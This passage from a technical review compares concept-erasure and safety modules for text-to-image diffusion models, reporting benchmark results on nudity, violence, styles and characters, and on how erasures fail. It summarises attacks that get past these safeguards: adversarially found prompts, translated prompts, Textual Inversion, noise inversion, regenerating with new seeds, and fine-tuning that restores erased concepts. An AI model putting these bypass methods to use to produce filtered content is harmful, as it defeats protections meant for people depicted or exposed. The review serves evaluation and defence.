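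The method did worse on violence. Q16 still flagged 25 to 30 per cent of pictures from Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts, down from more than 96 per cent. The list of unwanted terms was "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", which does not cover a strangling or a burning house. The developer must still describe the concept even though the method reads the image, and Choi and colleagues name the choice of terms as a limitation.

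### Does reading the image work better?

Three of these groups tested nudity removal with some of the same attack tools. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures before and after protection.

| Method | What it reads or changes | Prompting4Debugging | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCE | Reads and edits the text embedding | 75.7 → 4.4 | 63.6 → 1.9 | 97.2 → 27.5 |
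| DES | Changes the text encoder | 94.9 → 0.7 | 73.9 → 0.4 | 95.8 → 18.3 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | Reads and edits noise predictions | 85.4 → 2.6 | 94.9 → 16.4 | 65.5 → 5.9 |

The two text-based methods did better on MMA-Diffusion, which makes sense because its prompts avoid explicit words but keep an explicit meaning that the embedding still captures. Detect-and-Guide, which reads the image, also did relatively poorly on these prompts.

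Concept Removal Guidance has the lowest rate on UnlearnDiff, but this is weak evidence that reading the half-made image works better than reading the prompt. The unprotected models' rates differ by more than 30 points, and the groups used different NudeNet thresholds. Ahn and Jung also gave the attack full access to the model protected by DES. Choi and colleagues instead used established sets of adversarial prompts, and they warn that prompts adapted to their method may still get through.

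### Misses and false alarms

If CGCE misses a harmful prompt, the base model generates the picture with no protection, as with SafeCFG. A detector that runs at every step can miss the concept at one step and catch it at the next, though corrections have less effect as the picture takes shape.

False alarms cause these modules to alter pictures from harmless prompts. CGCE's nudity classifier caught 99.2 per cent of more than 3,000 unsafe prompts, but it also flagged 7.18 per cent of ordinary COCO captions. With the T5-XXL text encoder, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use, it flagged 11.32 per cent. If one in every hundred prompts sent to a service asked for nudity and these rates held, 10,000 prompts would include 100 unsafe ones and 9,900 harmless ones. The first classifier would catch 99 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flag about 711 of the harmless ones, so almost nine in ten of the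 altered pictures would come from harmless prompts.

Nguyen and Patel call the false-alarm rate of 7.18 per cent low and point out that quality scores barely change, with FID improving from 16.79 to 16.10. At that rate, however, the classifier would have altered about 2,150 of the 30,000 captions. The Van Gogh classifier was much more precise. Unlike SafeCFG, it left the other artists' pictures in the test unchanged.

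The best available sign of false alarms in the image-based methods is the FID between the base model's and the protected model's pictures for 1,000 ordinary captions. Detect-and-Guide scored 23.67, compared with 41.14 for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Concept Removal Guidance scored 36.05, compared with 51.74 for fixed negative guidance. Both methods still changed clean pictures, but less than guidance without a comparable check did. They were tested under different settings, so their scores can't be used to rank them against each other.

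The damage from a false alarm depends on what the module changes and by how much. CGCE edits the embedding, which can affect the whole picture. Detect-and-Guide mostly confines its change to a region, so if it misclassifies a beige sofa as skin, it might spoil the sofa but leave the rest of the room intact. GLoCE's internal gate limits mistakes in a similar way. Concept Removal Guidance makes only a small correction if the score is just above the threshold.

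### What the checks cost in time

A classifier on the text embedding, such as CGCE's, only needs to run before generation. Nguyen and Patel measured 2.76 seconds per picture with CGCE and 4.02 with SAFREE, compared with 2.73 with ESD, which adds no steps to generation.

Detect-and-Guide and Concept Removal Guidance need a prediction for the unwanted concept at every step, in addition to the usual two, so 50 steps take 150 predictions instead of 100. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* reports that such a third prediction raises time and memory to 1.5 times the usual, based on Safe Latent Diffusion and a related method, SEGA. Nguyen and Patel found a much smaller difference, measuring 2.81 seconds for Safe Latent Diffusion. Differences in software and hardware may explain the gap, since a graphics card with spare capacity can compute several predictions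 at once.

Generation time can grow quickly with the number of concepts removed. *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark of removal methods, found that most took around 7 seconds per picture on its hardware. In a passage on SEGA, it reports 170 seconds for a picture with 50 concepts removed. Concept Removal Guidance can combine several terms in one list to avoid making a separate prediction for each, but a long list may describe each concept less clearly.

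A service could save time by running a quick check on every prompt and using the image detector only on suspicious ones. *Keep It CALM* (2026) also sorts prompts before correcting them, on both the text side and the image side. A harmless-looking prompt would pass such a filter and skip the image detector, even though reading the image helps most with these prompts.

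## How the modules perform in tests by other groups

Most of the figures so far for SPM, Receler and SafeCFG come from the groups that designed those methods, who also chose the concepts, prompts and detectors. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that early evaluations of concept erasure often used only a few direct prompts for the target and coarse measures of everything else. Several groups have since built benchmarks that apply the same tests to many methods.

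*Six-CD* and *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) both test SPM. For *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 60 visual styles and 20 kinds of object so that a classifier could recognise them reliably. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* and *Erasing More Than Intended?* test Receler.

| Benchmark | Module | Base model | Erased concepts | Prompts | Detector |
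|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six-CD* | SPM | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Harm, nudity, and five each of celebrities, characters, objects and styles | 991 for harm, 1,539 for nudity, four templates for the rest | Q16, NudeNet, a celebrity detector, trained classifiers, CLIP for styles |
| Zhang and colleagues | SPM | Fine-tuned 1.5 | 50 styles, 20 objects | One template naming an object and a style | Trained classifiers |
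| *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* | Receler | 1.5 | Ten each of celebrities, styles and characters, plus nudity, violence and disturbing content | About 10,000 per concept | Celebrity detector, Q16, a vision-language model |
| *Erasing More Than Intended?* | Receler | 1.4 | 43 objects, artists and other concepts | More than ten per concept, ten pictures each | CLIP |

None of these papers proposes its own erasure method, but *UnlearnCanvas* has four authors who also designed SalUn, one of the nine methods it compares, and SalUn did well.

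### Removing named concepts

*Six-CD* shows most clearly what SPM can and cannot remove. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased concept.

| Erased concept | Base model | SPM | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 94.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Characters | 97.0 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| Objects | 93.4 | 50.3 | 8.2 |
| Nudity | 81.0 | 80.3 | 12.0 |
| Harm | 76.8 | 76.9 | 50.7 |

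The result for characters supports Lyu and colleagues, who said that SPM had removed Mickey from their pictures even though CLIP still matched most of them to "Mickey". *Six-CD* used a classifier trained to recognise characters, which no longer detected the erased character in most pictures. The test covered only five characters, but it suggests that the CLIP error rate understated the erasure.

SPM has more trouble erasing everyday objects. Half of the pictures still showed the erased object, and Tu and colleagues also reported a poor result for objects when they compared SPM with their own method. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap, with their classifier recognising the erased object in 29 per cent of SPM's pictures and 8 per cent of ESD's.

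In independent tests, SPM removed styles less well than ESD, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that it removed painters' styles about as well as ESD or better. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang and colleagues recognised the erased style in 39 per cent of SPM's pictures and 1.4 per cent of ESD's. In *Six-CD*, SPM lowered a CLIP-based style score from 0.314 to just 0.306, while ESD lowered it to 0.224. One possible reason is that the benchmarks may not have doubled the adapter's strength, as Lyu and colleagues recommend for styles. Both used the designers' published settings, at least in part, but neither mentions the doubling. Many of the styles in *UnlearnCanvas* are also image filters with names such as "Warm Love", rather than painters' styles.

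*Six-CD* also trained SPM on Stable Diffusion 3. The detection rate for celebrities fell from 98 to 14 per cent, but the characters SPM was meant to erase still appeared in every picture. All the scores for named concepts after erasure are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used very few pictures. The result still casts doubt on how easily the design carries over to newer models.

Receler removes named concepts more thoroughly. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, which used the designers' training settings, Receler reduced the share of pictures showing the target from 62.8 to 0.8 per cent for celebrities, from 63.8 to 3.8 for styles and from 68.3 to 2.6 for characters. The vision-language model that judged styles and characters was right only about 83 per cent of the time, so small differences between methods mean little. But Receler's lead over ESD and UCE on styles is much larger,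 as the target still appeared in 9.8 per cent of pictures with ESD and 36.3 per cent with UCE.

That benchmark leaves out everyday objects because its designers consider it unrealistic to remove something as general as a car. *Erasing More Than Intended?* tested them and found that Receler cut recognition of the erased object from 86.5 to 8.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues had reported 14.9 per cent on plain prompts, so the results agree well even though the tests used different objects and detectors.

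### Did SPM run with its nudity settings?

Lyu and colleagues reported that SPM removed 85.3 per cent of exposed body parts on I2P, but *Six-CD* found almost no effect. The difference it measured, between 81.0 and 80.3 per cent, is within its margin of error.

Lyu and colleagues counted body parts, while *Six-CD* counted pictures and chose prompts that led the base model to produce nudity at least four times out of five. The harder prompts cannot fully explain the difference in results, because ESD reduced nudity by 85 per cent on the same prompts.

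The settings are a more likely cause, because Lyu and colleagues used special, stronger settings for nudity. *Six-CD* states that it used official code, released adapters for some categories, and published settings where they existed, but it does not list the values for nudity. The result for harm also supports this explanation, because SPM had no effect on harm and Lyu and colleagues published no special settings for such a broad concept.

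Tu and colleagues also found SPM weak on nudity, as did Ahn and Jung. Both groups were promoting competing methods. None of these tests reproduces the 85.3 per cent figure, but they don't refute it. A developer who trains SPM on "nudity" with the ordinary settings will probably get little protection.

### Reworded, translated and machine-found prompts

Huang and colleagues' strongest claim for Receler is that it resists rewording, and the independent results largely support this. *Erasing More Than Intended?* tested synonyms of the erased concept, such as "kitten" for "cat". Recognition fell from 90.2 per cent in the base model to 20.0 with Receler, compared with 50.5 for ESD and 68.3 for UCE. The three methods ranked in the same order in Huang and colleagues' own test, where recognition with Receler was 17.6 per cent.

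Artists were an exception. After Receler erased an artist, CLIP still recognised the style in 45.3 per cent of pictures from paraphrased or related prompts, compared with 36.7 per cent after MACE erased the artist.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Receler had been trained only on English names, but the target appeared in 2.8 per cent of its pictures, the lowest rate among the seven methods. The rate was 11.6 per cent for UCE and 48.9 per cent for the base model.

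The results are worse for inappropriate content, where prompts often describe a scene without naming the category. The next table compares the benchmark's results with those of Huang and colleagues.

| Test of Receler | Huang and colleagues | *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pictures on I2P | 48.9 → 27.0% | 33.9 → 17.3% |
| Nudity | 743 → 115 detections on I2P | 51.5 → 16.3% of pictures on new prompts |
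| Machine-found prompts for nudity | 1.1% and 31.2% on two sets | 20.6% |

On I2P, the two groups found similar reductions with Receler, 45 and 49 per cent. Their starting rates differ, probably because Huang and colleagues counted a picture if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, while the benchmark lists only Q16 as its detector for this category. Safe Latent Diffusion did worse than Receler in Huang and colleagues' test but slightly better in the benchmark, where 16.0 per cent of its pictures were still flagged.

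Nudity fell less in the independent test, by 68 per cent instead of 85. The benchmark used different prompts and a different detector. It also trained one eraser on nudity, violence and disturbing content together, which may have weakened it on each.

The machine-found prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, 1,000 for each concept. Receler let through 0.9 per cent of the prompts for celebrities and characters and 2.0 per cent for styles, but 44.9 per cent for disturbing content. The benchmark did not adapt the prompts to Receler, so these rates are lower limits.

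SPM has no adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested it and eight other methods with UnlearnDiff, a stronger tool that searches for prompts that defeat each protected model. Every method left the target in more than 40 per cent of the resulting pictures, though many of SPM's erased concepts had already survived ordinary prompts.

### What happens to closely related concepts

Receler removes the target concept thoroughly but also severely damages related concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* measured how often CLIP recognised concepts that should have survived, with MACE as a comparison.

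| Relationship | Example | Base model (%) | Receler (%) | MACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Erase cat, keep tiger | 85.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Similar artists | Erase Van Gogh, keep Cézanne | 69.0 | 22.8 | 49.2 |
| Members of one group | Erase goldfish, keep guppy | 92.1 | 36.7 | 66.9 |
| Common pairs | Erase sun, keep moon | 88.5 | 57.5 | 70.7 |

Huang and colleagues had found a loss of only 5.8 points, but they tested the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. An airplane and a frog, for example, have much less in common than a guppy and a goldfish.

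*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* checked a wider range of concepts for damage. For each target, it took the 100 dictionary words with the highest CLIP similarity to the target and generated ten pictures per word. The requested thing appeared in 59.2 per cent of the base model's pictures, 53.5 per cent of UCE's, 31.6 per cent of Receler's and 26.0 per cent of ESD's. Some of the damaged concepts shared only a colour with the target. After Receler erased Pikachu, the number of successful pictures out of ten fell from eight to one for a banana and from ten to one for a yellow bird.

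SPM does much better at preserving other concepts, as its designers claimed. In *UnlearnCanvas*, the classifier still recognised 92.4 per cent of the other styles after SPM erased one style, and 90.8 per cent of the other objects after it erased an object. ESD's figures were 81.0 and 55.8 per cent. SalUn preserved about as much as SPM or more, and removed considerably more of the target, but SalUn's designers worked on the benchmark, so independent confirmation would be useful.

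SPM's gate seems to have failed when Zhang and colleagues erased combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. Dogs in other styles and other animals in Van Gogh's style should have survived, but the classifier recognised only 36 per cent of the former and 41 per cent of the latter. Even prompts that shared neither the object nor the style succeeded only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for ESD.

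The prompt template may explain this. The listed targets are whole sentences, such as "An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style". The prompt "An image of Cats in Picasso style" shares five of that sentence's eight words, so its token overlap is about 0.63 if each word is one token. The adapter would then run at almost two thirds of full strength on an unrelated subject. Giving SPM a short name for its target should reduce this problem.

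Lyu and colleagues showed only sample pictures for the use of many adapters. *Six-CD* tested this by erasing 1, 10 and then 50 celebrities and checking how well 44 others were preserved. SPM was among the methods that preserved the others well when one or ten celebrities were erased, but not when 50 were.

### The rest of the picture and overall quality

A good erasure method should also preserve the harmless parts of a prompt that names the target. If a prompt asks for Sonic wearing sunglasses on a rock beside a lake, the image should still show the sunglasses, rock and lake. Receler's mask is meant to protect such details, but Huang and colleagues measured its effect on other classes instead.

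*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* used a language model to list the things in each prompt other than the erased concept, and a vision-language model to check the pictures for them. The vision-language model found 56.4 per cent of them in the base model's pictures and 49.7 per cent in Receler's, the lowest share among the seven methods. The share for Concept Ablation was 60.1 per cent, perhaps because its substitute concept gives the model something definite to draw. The benchmark did not test Receler without its mask, so the mask may still help, but it does not make Receler better than the other methods at keeping the rest of the prompt in the picture.

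Receler did little harm to images generated from ordinary captions. Its average COCO-30k FID was 13.9 after erasing celebrities and 14.7 after erasing styles, against 13.2 for the base model. The average for characters was higher, at 16.3, mostly because of SpongeBob (26.270) and Stitch (25.455). The other eight characters averaged 13.9. Selective Amnesia's scores for SpongeBob and Stitch are almost the same as Receler's, at 26.292 and 25.444, and the two methods also nearly match on a second FID measure. Pictures or results may well have been mixed up, so the average for characters is unreliable.

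SPM had the second-best FID of the nine methods in *UnlearnCanvas*. In *Six-CD*, it was one of only two methods to maintain general quality after erasing 100 concepts.

Independent measurements of time also differ from the designers'. Lyu and colleagues put training at 1.2 GPU-hours per concept, *Six-CD* at 2.5 hours, and Zhang and colleagues at more than eight. Differences in hardware and training settings could account for much of this. *Six-CD* measured generation at 9.11 seconds per picture with one concept erased and 9.39 with 100. This increase is much smaller than the designers' figure of 0.15 seconds per adapter implies, since the other 99 adapters would have added almost 15 seconds. Because the gate has a single value for each prompt, software could combine all the corrections with the weights once before generating the picture, but *Six-CD* does not state whether it did this.

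### SafeCFG has no comparable record

None of the four benchmarks includes SafeCFG, and the evidence for it still comes from the tests by Pan and colleagues. Three of the benchmarks first appeared before SafeCFG, and the fourth came out only a month after it.

The prompts in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* would suit a test of SafeCFG's detector well. A language model wrote those for nudity, violence and disturbing content, so they could be used to test whether the detector recognises harm outside I2P, the source of its training data. The benchmark's detailed but harmless prompts about cartoon characters could reveal false alarms that plain COCO captions miss. *Six-CD* is less suitable because it takes some of its prompts from I2P.

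A newer benchmark, *eval-unlearn* (2026), lets outside developers add their own methods and publishes the full settings of each run on a public leaderboard. If SPM were run there, readers could at least see which nudity settings were used.

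## What stays in the model when its weights are left intact

SPM, Receler and SafeCFG suppress a concept only while they are running. Without the module, each layer computes Wx as before, and the model draws the concept as well as it ever did. The protection a module gives therefore depends on who controls the software that runs the model.

### Hosted services and published weights

On a hosted service, the company runs the model on its own computers and chooses the modules, guidance scale and sampling program, so users cannot switch a module off. Users control the wording of the prompt and, on some services, an uploaded picture or the random seed. The failure rates that matter for such a service are therefore those on reworded and machine-found prompts.

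When a company publishes the weights, the download contains an unaltered base model, so anyone who wants the erased concept can run the model without the module or detector. Others may lose the protection by accident, for instance by using software that ignores SPM's gate or cannot load Receler's erasers. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that people with enough access to a model's parameters can circumvent methods that act during generation, and they give this as the reason later research turned to editing the weights.

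An edit protects little if the original model is also public. An ESD version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 restricts only people who choose it over the ordinary v1.4. A company could erase a concept before releasing a new model, so that no unedited copy circulates. Editing then has an advantage over a module, provided the concept stays erased.

A hosted service also has to decide whether to publish its modules. Lyu and colleagues offer trained SPMs on their project page, where other developers can reuse and examine them. But if a service runs a public module on a public model, an attacker can build the same system and, without the service noticing, look for prompts that defeat it.

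### Folding an adapter into the weights

A developer who wants to publish a protected model as a single file can merge SPM's correction into the weights, if the adapter runs at a fixed strength γ. The new weight matrix is

W′ = W + γ v_sig v_regᵀ

where v_sig v_regᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v_sig times the j-th number of v_reg. Multiplying W′ by x gives Wx + γ(v_reg · x) v_sig, so the output is the same as with a separate adapter, for every input.

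The adapter cannot be merged into a single fixed matrix when γ depends on the prompt. Suppose a layer receives the input (3, 1) while processing two different prompts, and the gate is 1 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other. With the vectors from the earlier example, the adapter adds (−4, 1) in the first case and (−0.8, 0.2) in the second. A fixed matrix always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot produce both results. An operator could compute a new W′ for each prompt, but would still need to run the gate and keep the original weights.

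Folding therefore means giving up the gate, and SPM's ablation on Mickey suggests how much more this changes other concepts. The FID between pictures of Snoopy made before and after the erasure was 31.28 with the gate and 50.33 without it. For "legislator" it rose from 10.67 to 27.29, a larger proportional increase, probably because the gate had been holding the adapter to a small fraction of its strength there. Removal of Mickey improved without the gate. A folded SPM may still disturb other concepts less than ESD, which scored 55.18 for "legislator" after erasing Snoopy, though the two tests erased different characters.

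The side effects on unrelated prompts probably grow with the number of adapters. On an unrelated prompt, the twenty gated adapters in the earlier example added up to about 0.9 of a full correction or to four full corrections, depending on their directions. Folded at full strength, they would add up to about 4.5 or twenty. A developer could fold them at a lower strength, but this would also weaken the erasure.

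Receler's erasers cannot be merged into the model's weights because they contain a nonlinear function, GELU. SafeCFG's detector cannot be merged either, because it sits outside the U-Net. The nearest equivalent to merging in SafeCFG is its second training stage, which lost much of the picture quality that the detector preserves.

Merging the add-on module into the model's weights guards against a recipient accidentally leaving it out, since there is no separate file to forget. Someone who can get the original model can still avoid the erasure, and the developer can no longer switch it off.

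### When the request arrives as a picture

SPM's gate and SafeCFG's detector take only text as input. People also use image generators to complete or alter existing pictures, and those pictures can supply the concept even when it is not in the prompt.

Lu and colleagues (not the Lyu of the SPM paper) tested seven weight-editing methods on ten objects and three painting styles. In one test, the unedited model began a picture and the edited model finished it. When the edited model took over after 5 of the 50 steps, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 43 per cent of pictures with UCE and 33 per cent with ESD-u. After 10 steps, the figures were 62 and 37 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when the unedited model ran all 50 steps.

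In another test, the group hid part of a picture of the concept and had edited models fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, but this is weak evidence because it was given the whole picture, including the part that had not been hidden. The CLIP score inside the filled area is better evidence, and it was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, a method trained against adversarial prompts. Another edited model still completed a recognisable *Starry Night*.

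These tests included no add-on modules, so their behavior can only be predicted from their designs. If a user uploads half a picture and asks the program to complete it, SPM's gate has little in the prompt to respond to, and the adapter runs weakly. SafeCFG's detector should classify the prompt as clean and leave ordinary guidance on. Receler's eraser works on image features and always runs at full strength, so it may do better, although its training always included the target's name. Detect-and-Guide and Concept Removal Guidance check the image itself and seem most likely to detect the concept.

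Erased concepts can also return through the empty prompt during image editing. To prevent this, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight-editing method that constrains the predictions for both the target and the empty prompt. SPM and Receler do not aim to change the prediction for the empty prompt, since their erasing losses cover only the prediction for the target, and SPM's anchoring loss only keeps the predictions for other texts as they were.

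### Models without guidance

SafeCFG acts only through guidance, so it does not suit fast models such as SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, which have the effect of guidance built in. These models do not compute the separate empty-prompt prediction that the detector would replace.

An operator could add a second pass, but a fast model would then lose much of the speed that makes it attractive. The detector would also need retraining. In the earlier example, ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 turned a prediction of 0.5 for a harmful prompt into 2.75. A fast model trained to imitate that result predicts about 2.75 from the start, so a detector trained on predictions near 0.5 is not suited to it. Pan and colleagues tested SafeCFG with guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and SDXL, so its performance on fast models is unknown.

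Other methods that correct the picture during generation may also work poorly with a fast model, because it runs for only a few steps. Detect-and-Guide's five-step warm-up could take up the whole run. SPM and Receler change the layers directly and need no guidance, but a developer has to train them for the new network, and Receler needs separate cross-attention layers.

### Combining guidance with an edited model

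Safety guidance may stop working when a developer adds it to a model with edited weights, hoping that each method will catch what the other misses. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a "fundamental incompatibility" between current training-based and training-free safety methods.

The running example suggests why. In the base model, the empty prompt gives 0.2 and "nudity" gives 0.5, so negative guidance subtracts some multiple of 0.3. If ESD reaches its target exactly, "nudity" gives −0.1 and the difference becomes −0.3. Suppose a reworded prompt still gets 0.5 from the edited model. Subtracting the difference once would then raise the prediction to 0.8, further towards nudity, instead of lowering it to 0.2. Real predictions are less tidy, but negative guidance relies on the model's representation of nudity, so it is bound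 to work less well when an edit has changed that representation.

The paper's remedy is to replace the word with an embedding extracted from harmful images. This restores the guidance, but the developer needs such images and must repeat the extraction for each edited model. The embeddings do show some potential to transfer between models.

With the weights intact, the program can simply switch an SPM adapter off while it computes the prediction for "nudity" and on again for the user's prompt, so the guidance still has an accurate direction to push away from. Lyu and colleagues propose combining SPM with safeguards at other stages but report no test of such a combination.

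### Does editing the weights remove the concept?

Critics of add-on modules can fairly object that the concept is still in the model. But the same is true of many edited models.

Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which an edit steers the model away from the concept when the prompt asks for it, from removal, in which the edit makes pictures of the concept improbable whatever the prompt. To tell the two apart, they used the test in which the base model begins the picture, and Textual Inversion, which searches for a text embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept again.

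The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested concept. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, Textual Inversion | Erased concept, begun by base model (10 steps) | Unrelated concepts |
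|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With an ordinary prompt, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. The search then recovers it in most of the pictures from UCE and in almost none of those from gradient ascent. The three methods that best resist the search also do the most damage to the model, which then draws unrelated concepts recognisably 10 to 23 percentage points less often than with the other four.

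SPM and Receler would count as avoidance, since they train towards the same kind of target as ESD and leave the original knowledge in place by design. By this measure they do only slightly worse than UCE or ESD-x, whose edited weights also keep much of the concept. They do worse than gradient ascent, but gradient ascent produces a model that fails on nearly half of unrelated requests, which a general image service would probably not accept.

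An erasure method can pass one test and fail another. STEREO resisted Textual Inversion, but the concept still appeared in 21 per cent of pictures that the base model had begun. Lu and colleagues also added extra noise after each denoising step, tried several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the erased concept. This brought back a church where searches for prompts and embeddings had failed, including in models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO. Keeping the best of several pictures raises the test's success rate, but a determined user can do the same. None of the thirteen concepts was as abstract as violence, so the results may not hold for the broad categories that are hardest for modules to handle.

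### What the starting noise can recover

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, ran the denoising process backwards from images of an erased concept to find starting noise that would reproduce each one. They tested nine erasure methods, including SPM, on six concepts.

An edited model that had really lost the concept should need very unusual noise to draw it. The group therefore measured how far the probability of the recovered noise departs from that of ordinary random noise, and divided this by the same measure for everyday photographs. A ratio of 2 means that the noise recovered from pictures of the concept is twice as far from ordinary as the noise recovered from everyday photographs. The ratio varies between concepts even before erasure, so an edited model's ratio should be compared with the unedited model's ratio for the same concept.

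| Concept | Unedited model | SPM | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| Church | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Neither method changes the ratio much, and in several rows it falls slightly when it should rise. A detector found nudity in all the reproduced nude pictures, both for every method and for the unedited model. The pictures were thus about as reachable after editing the weights with ESD as after attaching SPM.

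The ratio can mislead when an edit damages the whole model. EraseDiff, another weight-editing method, scored only 0.54 for nudity because the noise needed to produce everyday photographs was almost fourteen times as far from ordinary noise as it was with the unedited model.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that many different sets of starting noise can produce the same picture. For each target, they ran the search from ten unrelated photographs and got ten clearly distinct sets of noise. All ten reproduced the target, though somewhat less accurately, so blocking one set would leave many others.

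It is unclear how much this proves about the model's memory. The starting noise holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it could carry most of the picture itself. When the group cut a photograph of a church into small squares and shuffled them, the process roughly reproduced that image too, though no model should remember it. The copy was much less accurate than for the intact church, and its noise was less probable, so the test does reflect something about which images the model is likely to produce. But it requires the weights and a picture of the concept, and someone who already has the picture gains little from making the model reproduce it.

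Komaei Koma and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which the user keeps the prompt and generates again with new random noise. Of 4,000 images from erased models, nearly 1,000 still contained the concept. Among prompts that had given a safe picture with the benchmark's fixed noise, the concept came back in up to 55 per cent of generations with other noise, depending on the method. No one had searched for special prompts or noise. This matters for hosted services, where a dissatisfied user will often generate again.

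The group blames the way developers train, because a training run has a limited number of steps and much of the random noise drawn in those steps would not have led to the concept anyway. Their remedy weights each sample by a classifier's confidence that the resulting picture shows the concept, divided by the average confidence in the batch. If four samples score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the first sample gets nearly all of the weight. This cut the rate at which nudity returned by an average of 67 per cent across four methods. SPM and Receler also start from randomly drawn noise during training, so they may have the same gap, and the same weighting could be added to their erasing losses.

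### When someone fine-tunes the model afterwards

People who download a model often train it further on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven weight-editing methods and then fine-tuned the edited models on other material of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities, which they had not selected to restore the erased ones.

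The table shows how often, in per cent, detectors found the erased concepts before and after this fine-tuning for four of the methods on version 1.4.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0.0 → 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
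| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back. Some models drew an erased object when prompted for a different one, such as an automobile instead of an airplane.

UCE held up well, although it had removed little unsafe content. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it is more stable because it directly maps the concept's name to something more general within the cross-attention layers. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), however, light fine-tuning intended to reactivate erased concepts brought them back with high visual quality after both ESD and UCE.

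To explain the accidental returns, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified model that consists of a single matrix. Suppose an edit has set the matrix to zero along the directions that represent the erased concept. Fine-tuning then pushes the matrix back along those directions with a force of at least

2 × √(share of noise in the training image) × √(overlap)

where the overlap measures how far the directions of the new training coincide with those of the erased concept. With a noise share of 0.25 and an overlap of 0.36, the force is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The group concludes that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The formula supports less than that, because it uses the direction of the new training that overlaps least. If even one of those directions is at right angles to the erased concept, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The experiments are stronger evidence than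 the formula.

An add-on module may have an advantage here. Fine-tuning the base model does not overwrite SPM's vectors, which the developer stores separately and can reattach afterwards. It is not yet clear whether they still work in the altered network. Sample pictures from community models suggest that they often do, but the nudity adapter had to run at double strength on one of them. No one has repeated the before-and-after test with SPM or Receler attached, though it would be easy to do. SafeCFG's detector would still recognise the same prompts if the fine-tuning left the text encoder unchanged, but its output might no longer produce the intended noise prediction.

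Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a later user unknowingly restores a concept that the developer had removed. The user of an edited model cannot tell from the file that the erasure has stopped working. With an add-on module, the user can at least check whether it is loaded, but has to run a new test to find out whether it still works.

### What a removable module makes easier

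When the weights are left intact, an operator who controls the system can restore the base model exactly by removing the add-on modules, whereas undoing an edit requires a saved copy of the old weights. If a company obtains a licence for a cartoon character, or finds that an eraser is spoiling harmless pictures, it can withdraw that module the same day and leave the others running.

Modules also suit operators who face different rules in different places. Lyu and colleagues envisage a library of adapters from which a developer picks those that local law and social norms require. Twenty adapters allow more than a million combinations, and with edited weights an operator would need a separate model for each one it used. Adapters affect one another's targets, so some combinations will work better than others, and the operator still has to test the ones it uses.

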